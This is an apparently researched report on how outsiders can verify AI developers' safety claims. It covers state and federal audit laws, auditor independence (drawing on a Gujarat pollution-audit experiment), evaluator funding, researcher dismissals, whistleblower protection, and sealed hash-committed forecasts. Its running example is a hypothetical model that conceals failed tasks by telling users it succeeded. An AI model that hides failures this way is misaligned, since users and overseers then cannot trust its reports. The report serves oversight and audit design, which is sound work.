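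Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a narrower audit that covers only the Act's requirements for AI frameworks, which are the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risk.

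On either reading, the developer's own framework supplies many of the criteria, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a weak framework. The audit would cover the concealment milestone only if the framework relied on that milestone in some way.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer in Illinois will therefore find it harder to hide an adverse opinion, though much depends on what it can redact.

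The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would go further. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, with the same 30-day deadline for publication. The auditor would have to describe any material departures from the framework, the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed. But the developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. Auditors normally keep detailed records of their evidence so that others can check their work, and strict limits on notes would make that difficult.

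The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, not just whether the developer had followed its own rules. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limit on its access.

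The verifier would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much closer to what the public wants to know, but it is a poor audit criterion because two competent verifiers could value the benefits very differently. The criteria for a compliance audit can be precise but too lenient. The bill partly addresses both problems by directing the department to set minimum requirements for frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments.

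The bill would also override state laws on frontier audits, including Illinois's, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In mid-September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's third-party audits, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News).

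California has begun by setting rules for AI auditors, in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation must report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found about any model. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards will count as relevant evidence but won't settle the case. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

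President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on 29 September. It has four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. The outsider assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the Accord, each company decides what its controls, monitoring and detection are intended to do. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Kumari, in *US AI accord*). The outsider's reports go to the board committee, and the Accord doesn't commit the company to publishing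 them.

| Measure | Who audits | Against what criteria | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Independent third party hired by the developer | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Third party hired by the developer | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
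| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Six-monthly reports go to the department and the developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated or registered auditors, if a developer chooses to hire one | State criteria for auditors, due by 2028 under SB 813 | Criteria for auditors, but no required findings about models |
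| White House Accord | "Auditor or evaluator" that each company chooses | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Nothing required |

### Would early audits give false comfort?

The main objection to requiring audits now is that nobody has agreed how to do them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits, described standards for developers' work with outside assessors as "nascent" and called for a programme to accredit auditors. Desai similarly points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

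The reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois law doesn't solve this. American accountants use that phrase for rules on how auditors should plan their work, gather evidence and report. The rules don't define a concealed failure or an acceptable catastrophic risk, so an auditor could follow them carefully and still sign an opinion on a claim that means very little. If readers took the signature for reasonable assurance when the audit was no better than limited assurance, they would be 93% confident in the earlier example when they should be 74% confident.

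Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that fixing the methods now would be worse, because the science is changing too fast. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, says the bill sets one public standard, lets competing verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law.

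Financial auditing developed through practice, and some of its most important lessons came from failures. In 1938 it emerged that roughly a fifth of the reported assets of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had broadly followed the custom of the day, which didn't require them to inspect warehouse stock or write to the customers who supposedly owed the company money. The profession made both checks standard the following year.

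Auditors could learn from that case because the fraud came to light. A false claim about concealed failures might never be exposed, and if the risk is catastrophic, a bad audit could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens. AI auditors would therefore have to look for their own mistakes by planting false claims and having a second team redo some audits from scratch. While they are learning, they would do less harm with narrow opinions on things they can measure, such as a concealment rate on a named test, than with broad opinions that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

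## Does it matter who chooses, pays and can punish the verifier?

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit an outside audit of their emissions every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as large AI developers in Illinois will from 2028. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to measure how much this arrangement distorted the audits and test the effect of changing it.

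### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The old system had strict rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors competed on price. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that the researchers thought could cost 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

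The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- *Random assignment:* the researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- *Central payment:* auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
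- *Re-checks:* staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Accuracy pay:* in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also re-checked some factories that had stayed under it. Auditors had reported that 93% of those factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

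The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut back. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

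These figures give some idea of how much a dependent verifier's confirmation should raise an outsider's confidence in a claim. If auditors never failed a reading that met the limit, they passed about 65% of violations under the old system and 14% under the new one. An outsider who thought a claim was 60% likely to be true should raise that to about 70% if an auditor under the old system confirmed it, and to 91% if an auditor under the new system did. The earlier example assumed that a reviewer who depends on the developer for their next contract would confirm 60% of false claims, which now looks realistic.

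### What carries over to AI

The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a verifier's qualifications alone. Gujarat's auditors were certified, could lose their certification, and had to leave a client after three years, yet they filed many false reports. An auditor whom an AI developer hires and nobody re-checks would have similar incentives.

It is much harder to say which of the four changes AI governance should copy, because the researchers introduced them together. They doubted that some would work alone. A flat fee from a common fund, for instance, wouldn't stop a factory from choosing a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump.

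Smokestack readings are also easier to check than most claims about AI. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar results from the same chimney. The hypothetical concealment milestone is fairly similar, since a second team can regrade the same transcripts. But if two teams disagree about whether a model's catastrophic risk is "very low", nobody knows which is wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the re-checkers will say.

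Planted cases would partly solve this, because the payer knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever pays the auditor secretly changes the thing being measured and checks whether the auditor reports the change. Planting concealments in transcripts, as in the earlier audit example, would test the auditor in the same way.

In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, so factories had reason to clean up once the regulator was getting accurate reports. More honest AI audits might not make models safer unless a government, an insurer or the developer's customers act on them.

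### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). But developers give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for other research and engineering. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing this access, even though it doesn't pay for the assessments.

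AVERI, the auditing research institute that Miles Brundage runs, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help validate safety claims, and it pays some of its assessors in cash or credits.

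Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a better funding system, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A harsh report could put both that business and the evaluation fee at risk. Arthur Andersen was in the same position as auditor of the energy company Enron. It earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American history.

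Evaluators that refuse developers' money still need other funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that much of this funding traces back to the industry. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and their investors had a similar relationship with the groups that assessed them.

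These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show which way an evaluator would be biased. Many of the charities support this work because they fear an AI catastrophe, so their grantees may have more reason to alarm the public than to reassure it. An outsider who suspects this should give more weight to METR's finding that a risk is very low and less to its warnings. If the funders' stakes in AI companies matter more, the outsider should do the opposite.

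Ties between staff and developers are easier to regulate. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, and its AEF-1 standard includes a question about whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses recent jobs and pending offers. During METR's study of Anthropic's research, for example, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer was still "No". His source is METR's own disclosures of the talks, but a stricter standard would have required the evaluator to step aside or wait. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

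Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has had ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, though it isn't public whether this gave Anthropic any control. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a large financial reason to stay on good terms with that company.

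### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September, less than a week after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators inside, the Forum published an open letter that more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several evaluation organisations. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked for five things:

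- evaluators with full editorial control that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with one, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree
- openness about methods, findings and access, with only narrow, temporary redactions
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
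- access equal to that of the developer's own senior risk staff.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition. Ordinary fees from a developer do not, although an evaluator can still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The signatories tried to address this in the fourth condition, which asks for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Some signatories would gain work if developers accepted these terms, but the terms would also make it harder for them to earn money from developers in other ways.

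### Who gets invited back?

A developer can pressure even an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can decide not to invite the evaluator back. METR has acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after each review, so it can expect nine more reviews on average. If one harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, the expected number falls to six. An evaluator that cares about safety might reasonably think that three more chances to find something serious are worth more than one harsh report. The pressure to soften reports is hard to resist because the evaluator can have good reasons for giving in to it.

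Developers can bias the published reviews by choosing who evaluates them, even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly. Some evaluators are stricter than others, and if developers keep inviting the lenient ones, most published reviews will eventually come from lenient evaluators. Outsiders could partly correct for this if every evaluator published a list of the developers that had stopped working with it, and when.

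Measures to protect secrets can make evaluators more dependent on the developers they evaluate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks to rivals less likely, but a small evaluator that had committed its best staff to one developer would have more to lose by offending it.

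### The October dismissals

A developer has far more power over its own staff than over outside evaluators. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove this access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

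OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It did not publish the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

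The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. After a press report on Astra, OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked information about the internal design of its models. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

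Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have had good evidence of a leak but been unable to publish it without revealing the secret. But employees deciding whether to talk to an evaluator have no more evidence than the public, and they have more to lose. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

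This fear makes interviews less likely to expose false answers. In the earlier example, one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was false, and 20 random interviews had an 88% chance of exposing it. If half of those who know are too afraid to say so, the chance drops to 64%, and the evaluator would need about 41 interviews to get back to 88%. If all of them are too afraid, no number of interviews would expose the false answer.

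Private interviews reduce the fear only if the developer can't work out who said what. This is another reason for evaluators to draw many names at random from a staff list.

### Which laws protect staff who speak up?

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, according to The Hill. Legislators have since added some protection, mostly for reports to governments.

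California's SB 53 has the most specific rules on whistleblowing. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors.

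The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report internally or to the authorities and, in limited cases such as imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press. American federal law protects people who report securities violations, which could include misleading investors about safety, to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

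None of these laws clearly protects an employee who tells METR that the developer ran the concealment test ten times. METR is neither a government body nor the employee's superior, and the hidden runs may not have broken any law. Until legislators extend the protection to approved evaluators, developers could promise it in their contracts. These would list what staff may discuss, forbid punishment for discussing it in good faith, and let employees enforce the promise themselves. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff can interact with auditors. Such rules would also help a developer show that a dismissal was unrelated to what the employee told an auditor.

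### Ways to reduce dependence

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes pooled fees. Each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, so no single developer could stop paying an assessor it disliked. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could together reduce their payments, and assessors would have to please the whole industry instead of one company. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law.

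*Assignment by a third party* would stop developers from picking lenient evaluators. It would work best with many competent evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat researchers had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas few organisations can do work like METR's, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A developer would have to open its systems to people it hadn't chosen. It could keep the right to reject an evaluator for a stated security reason, provided the fund published the number of rejections.

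With a *fixed term*, a developer appoints an evaluator for a set period, such as three years, and can dismiss it only for defined misconduct. This delays the threat of not being rehired until the term is nearly over. The developer might be stuck with a poor evaluator, and the evaluator might grow too close to the people it works with. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore make assessors move on after a set period. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, but it wasn't enough, perhaps because an auditor who had to leave one factory still needed a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

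*Competing reviewers* can expose each other's mistakes if all of them publish, but using several disrupts the developer more and gives more people the chance to leak its secrets. A second reviewer also adds less if both come from the same small circle of funders and former colleagues. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and attract new experts. That could ease the shortage, but competition improves verification only if whoever chooses the verifier wants an accurate answer. In Gujarat, competition among auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

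An insurer would often want a careful verifier, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments, backed by laws that make developers liable for the harm their systems cause. They admit that catastrophic AI risks could be too widespread to insure in the usual way. Legislators could also make verifiers liable for careless confirmations. But a small nonprofit could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so it might refuse the work or qualify its conclusions so heavily that they were of little use. A verifier also wouldn't be held liable if nobody discovered that the claim was false.

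Re-checks would help with that, and a developer could allow them now without a new law. A second team would regrade a random fifth of the first evaluator's transcripts, including some with planted concealments, and publish how often the two disagreed. The developer would have to let more people see its transcripts, but the second team could work on the developer's premises. Outsiders would get a measured error rate for the evaluator.

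## What does a sealed prediction prove when it is opened?

Re-checks can show whether an evaluator counted concealed failures correctly, but not whether the developer decided what to count after seeing the results. A developer that narrowly missed its milestone could drop the crashed runs from the total, or switch to a version of the model that did better, and then announce success. To rule this out, the developer can make a *sealed prediction* before it sees the results. This is a dated forecast that the developer can't change later and that nobody else can read until it is opened.

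Developers' public statements are sometimes too vague for this purpose. Anthropic's jailbreak goal was one example, and METR has criticised a risk report for lacking falsifiable predictions.

A precise public forecast would fix the wording just as well, and a developer with nothing to hide should prefer one. Sealing is useful when a forecast contains a secret. The concealment milestone is harmless to publish, but a full forecast might name an unannounced model and the month the developer expects to finish it. It would also include the developer's honest estimate of its chances of meeting the milestone. A company that has promised customers a milestone will be reluctant to tell them it sees only a 40% chance of meeting it.

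### Sealing a forecast with a hash

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters called a *hash*. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. To seal a forecast, the developer takes five steps:

1. It writes the forecast in a file.
2. It adds a long string of random characters.
3. It computes the hash of the whole file.
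4. It publishes the hash with a trusted timestamp, which means that someone outside the company vouches for the date.
5. When the result is known, it publishes the forecast and the random string.

Anyone can then hash the opened file and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, the developer had written exactly those words by the date of the timestamp.

Cryptographers call such a scheme a *commitment*. It must be *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn the forecast from the published hash, and *binding*, meaning the developer can't later produce a different forecast that matches the same hash.

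Galileo used a scheme that wasn't binding. In 1610 he sent other astronomers the scrambled letters of a Latin sentence announcing that he had seen Saturn in a triple form. Kepler rearranged the same letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. If astronomers had found those moons before Galileo revealed his sentence, he could have claimed he had predicted them.

Modern hash functions are binding because nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash, but someone may later find a way. George, a pseudonymous AI worker who built a website for sealed predictions, quotes a 2011 forecast that used a hash function called SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A developer that used SHA-1 today might be able to prepare two forecasts with the same hash, one of success and one of failure, and open whichever turned out to be right.

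The random string makes the commitment hiding, which means a rival can't feasibly work out the prediction from its hash. Suppose the file contained only "We expect a concealment rate of X% on 30 June", with X given to one decimal place. A rival who guessed the wording could hash all 1,001 possible sentences, from 0.0% to 100.0%, in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Trying a thousand wordings would take about a million guesses. If the developer adds 64 random characters, each with 16 possible values, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for every sentence, which no computer could do.

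The timestamp has to come from a third party because a developer could edit the date on its own website. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, or the developer can publish the hash in a newspaper. Neither method reveals the forecast.

### What escrow adds

Outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the sealed file contains a useful forecast. The file could be blank or say "our models will become safer". The developer could also refuse to open it, or claim to have lost the random string.

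*Escrow* deals with these problems by having the developer deposit the forecast with a third party, such as a law firm or a nonprofit, which releases it under agreed conditions. This agent can read the forecast and reject it if reasonable people might disagree about whether it had come true. On the opening date, the agent publishes the forecast even if the developer has changed its mind.

The developer has to trust the agent not to leak the forecast, and the public has to trust the agent not to help the developer rewrite it. If the developer also publishes a hash of the forecast, and the agent confirms that the deposited file produces that hash, neither of them can later change the forecast unnoticed.

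| | Hash only | Escrow only | Hash and escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the forecast before it opens? | The developer | The developer and the agent | The developer and the agent |
| Who checks that it is precise? | Nobody | The agent | The agent |
| What if the developer won't open it? | It stays sealed | The agent releases it | The agent releases it |
| Who could change it unnoticed? | Nobody | The agent | Nobody |

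George's website combines some of these features. It publishes a hash of each forecast with a short public description, stores the encrypted text, and opens it automatically on a date the user chose. Users can't delete forecasts, so they can't quietly remove their mistakes. But nobody checks whether a forecast is precise, and George could decrypt any of them early. The site also sends every forecast to OpenAI's moderation service before sealing it, so OpenAI's competitors would have good reason not to use it. Timed-release encryption might one day open forecasts on a set date without a trusted operator, but George doesn't think it is ready.

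### A forecast for the milestone

A sealed forecast for the hypothetical concealment milestone might read as follows.

> We sealed Forecast 12 on 15 January, and the escrow agent will open it on 31 July, whatever the result. We predict that our model will conceal a failed task in fewer than 1% of runs, where concealing means telling the user, directly or by implication, that it succeeded. The outside evaluator named in the appendix will test the version that answers most of our paying customers' requests on 1 June, with the same safeguards and settings. The evaluator will draw 1,950 different tasks at random from our list of 5,000 held-out tasks, whose hash we attach, and finish one run on each by 30 June. The forecast passes if the evaluator finds no more than 12 concealments, and every run counts towards the total, including those that crash. We give this forecast a 70% chance of passing,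 and a 40% chance that the model will conceal fewer than one in twenty of the tasks it fails. The forecast is void only if the evaluator closes down or catches fewer than 45 of 50 concealments planted by the escrow agent. If we cancel the test, refuse access or let the tasks leak into training, the forecast has failed.

The threshold of 12 comes from the earlier audit calculation. The second probability is about honesty after a failure, because the model could meet the main threshold just by failing less often.

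A developer could most easily leave itself a way out in the void clause, which sets out when the forecast doesn't count. If test tasks leaked into training, the result would mean little, but voiding the forecast for that reason would let a developer that expected to fail escape by allowing the leak. The sample therefore treats any problem within the developer's control as a failure.

Outsiders can't judge a 70% forecast from one outcome, because a well-judged 70% forecast still fails three times in ten. They can learn more from a series. Suppose a developer seals 20 unrelated forecasts and gives each an 80% chance. If its estimates are right, about 16 should come true. If the real chance is only 60%, 16 or more would come true only about 5% of the time. If the result fell well below 16, outsiders could discount the developer's other forecasts, such as Anthropic's statement about what its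 systems might do in early 2027.

### Opening only the winners

Hashes cost almost nothing, so a developer can seal many forecasts and open only the ones that come true. If it seals five unrelated forecasts that each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is

*1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%*

Outsiders who saw only the successful forecast would think the developer had foreseen something unlikely. The developer could even guarantee success by sealing 1,001 forecasts, one for each concealment rate from 0.0% to 100.0%, and opening only the correct one.

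The remedy is a numbered register in which every forecast has to be opened. Each public entry would give the forecast's number, hash, subject and opening date, so outsiders would know in advance that there were five forecasts about concealment. Each entry would include the hash of the one before it, so it would be obvious if anyone removed or inserted an entry. A forecast that stayed closed after its date would count as a failure. Outsiders should ignore any forecasts the developer sealed elsewhere.

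Even with a register, a developer could seal a "forecast" of a result it already knew. It might run the test privately on 1 June, seal the result on 2 June, and open it a month later. The sample forecast makes this difficult because the developer seals it in January, before finishing the model, and the grader draws the tasks afterwards.

A seal proves the date and wording of a forecast, but it doesn't prove that the reported outcome is true. A developer could keep to its sealed definition of concealment and still report 0.9% when the true figure was 2%. Cryptographic proofs about computations might eventually help verify the result, but for now someone has to check it.

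A seal can still make the developer's own announcement more informative. Suppose half of the false announcements in the earlier example depended on redefining success after the fact, and a seal prevented those. The rate of false announcements would fall from 80% to 40%, and an announcement would raise an outsider's belief from 60% to 79% instead of 65%. A verifier would have to deal with the remaining false announcements.

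### What happened when medical researchers declared their outcomes

Medical researchers have tried something similar on a large scale, though in public. Before they have results, they register a clinical trial's *primary outcome*, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. This is meant to stop them from choosing a more flattering one later. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure, and researchers look at 20 independent measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a success.

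*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
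| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. The researchers on those twelve might have been able to claim success if they could have chosen the outcome afterwards.

The drop is too large to plausibly be chance, but registration may not have caused it. Registration coincides exactly with the year 2000 in this sample, so the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around then. Ordinary heart care was improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The Institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that they can't show cause and effect, though they did find evidence against two other explanations. The later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the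 earlier ones did, and nearly all of them had some industry support, which would be expected to favour positive results.

Their list of trials gives another reason for caution. Work on 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the registry opened to the public in 2000, so the researchers can only have registered those trials partway through. Registering late may still have limited their freedom to choose outcomes, but it is a weaker constraint than declaring an outcome before the first patient enrols.

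Registration also does little good if nobody compares the results with what the researchers declared. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each trial's reported outcomes with those in a protocol written before the trial began, or in the registry entry if there was no such protocol. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had declared and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

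The team found discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%) and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

The 87% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes trials whose only faults concerned secondary outcomes. Thirteen trials, about a fifth, failed to report a primary outcome at all. The project didn't assess whether the changes made treatments look better than they were, but an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found such a bias in about half of the trials that researchers had checked for it.

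Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that a trial's original plan can be wrong and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. This is a fair point, and the reporting standard that COMPare applied lets researchers change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. But researchers in the trials COMPare checked had disclosed only about 14% of the outcomes they added. An AI developer will sometimes have a good reason to change a test too, and it could then seal a new forecast that explains the change, as long as the old one is still opened on its original date.

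Few readers would do the work of comparing a trial's documents, although the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours per trial, and for one trial it found three different sets of declared outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. For an AI forecast, the escrow agent could publish the comparison alongside the developer's announcement, listing every difference between the sealed wording and the reported result.

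### Has anyone sealed a safety forecast?

A limited search found no AI developer, evaluator or forecaster that had sealed a forecast about safety. The closest example is Anthropic's use of hashes to support its claims about security flaws in other people's software.

In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99% of what it had found was still unfixed, so Anthropic couldn't publish most of the details without helping attackers. Instead, it published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and of code that exploited the flaws. It promised to publish the file behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The post concedes that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

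Anthropic (2026) has since built a public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each file contains and doesn't include a random string, but a long technical description is hard enough to guess without one. Some of the ledger's rules would work well for forecasts. Anthropic never removes a hash, explains how to check an opened file against it, and leaves withdrawn entries visible.

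Other ledger rules would have to change for forecasts. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date when the company computed or published the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the date when one of them first saved a copy. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry without ever opening it. That is reasonable for vulnerability reports, which may be mistaken or duplicate known flaws, but a forecaster with the same right could withdraw every forecast that was about to fail.

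Anthropic has also been slow to open entries. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten that were still sealed after the company's 90-day window. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so this wasn't necessarily a breach. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat his counts from the public ledger.

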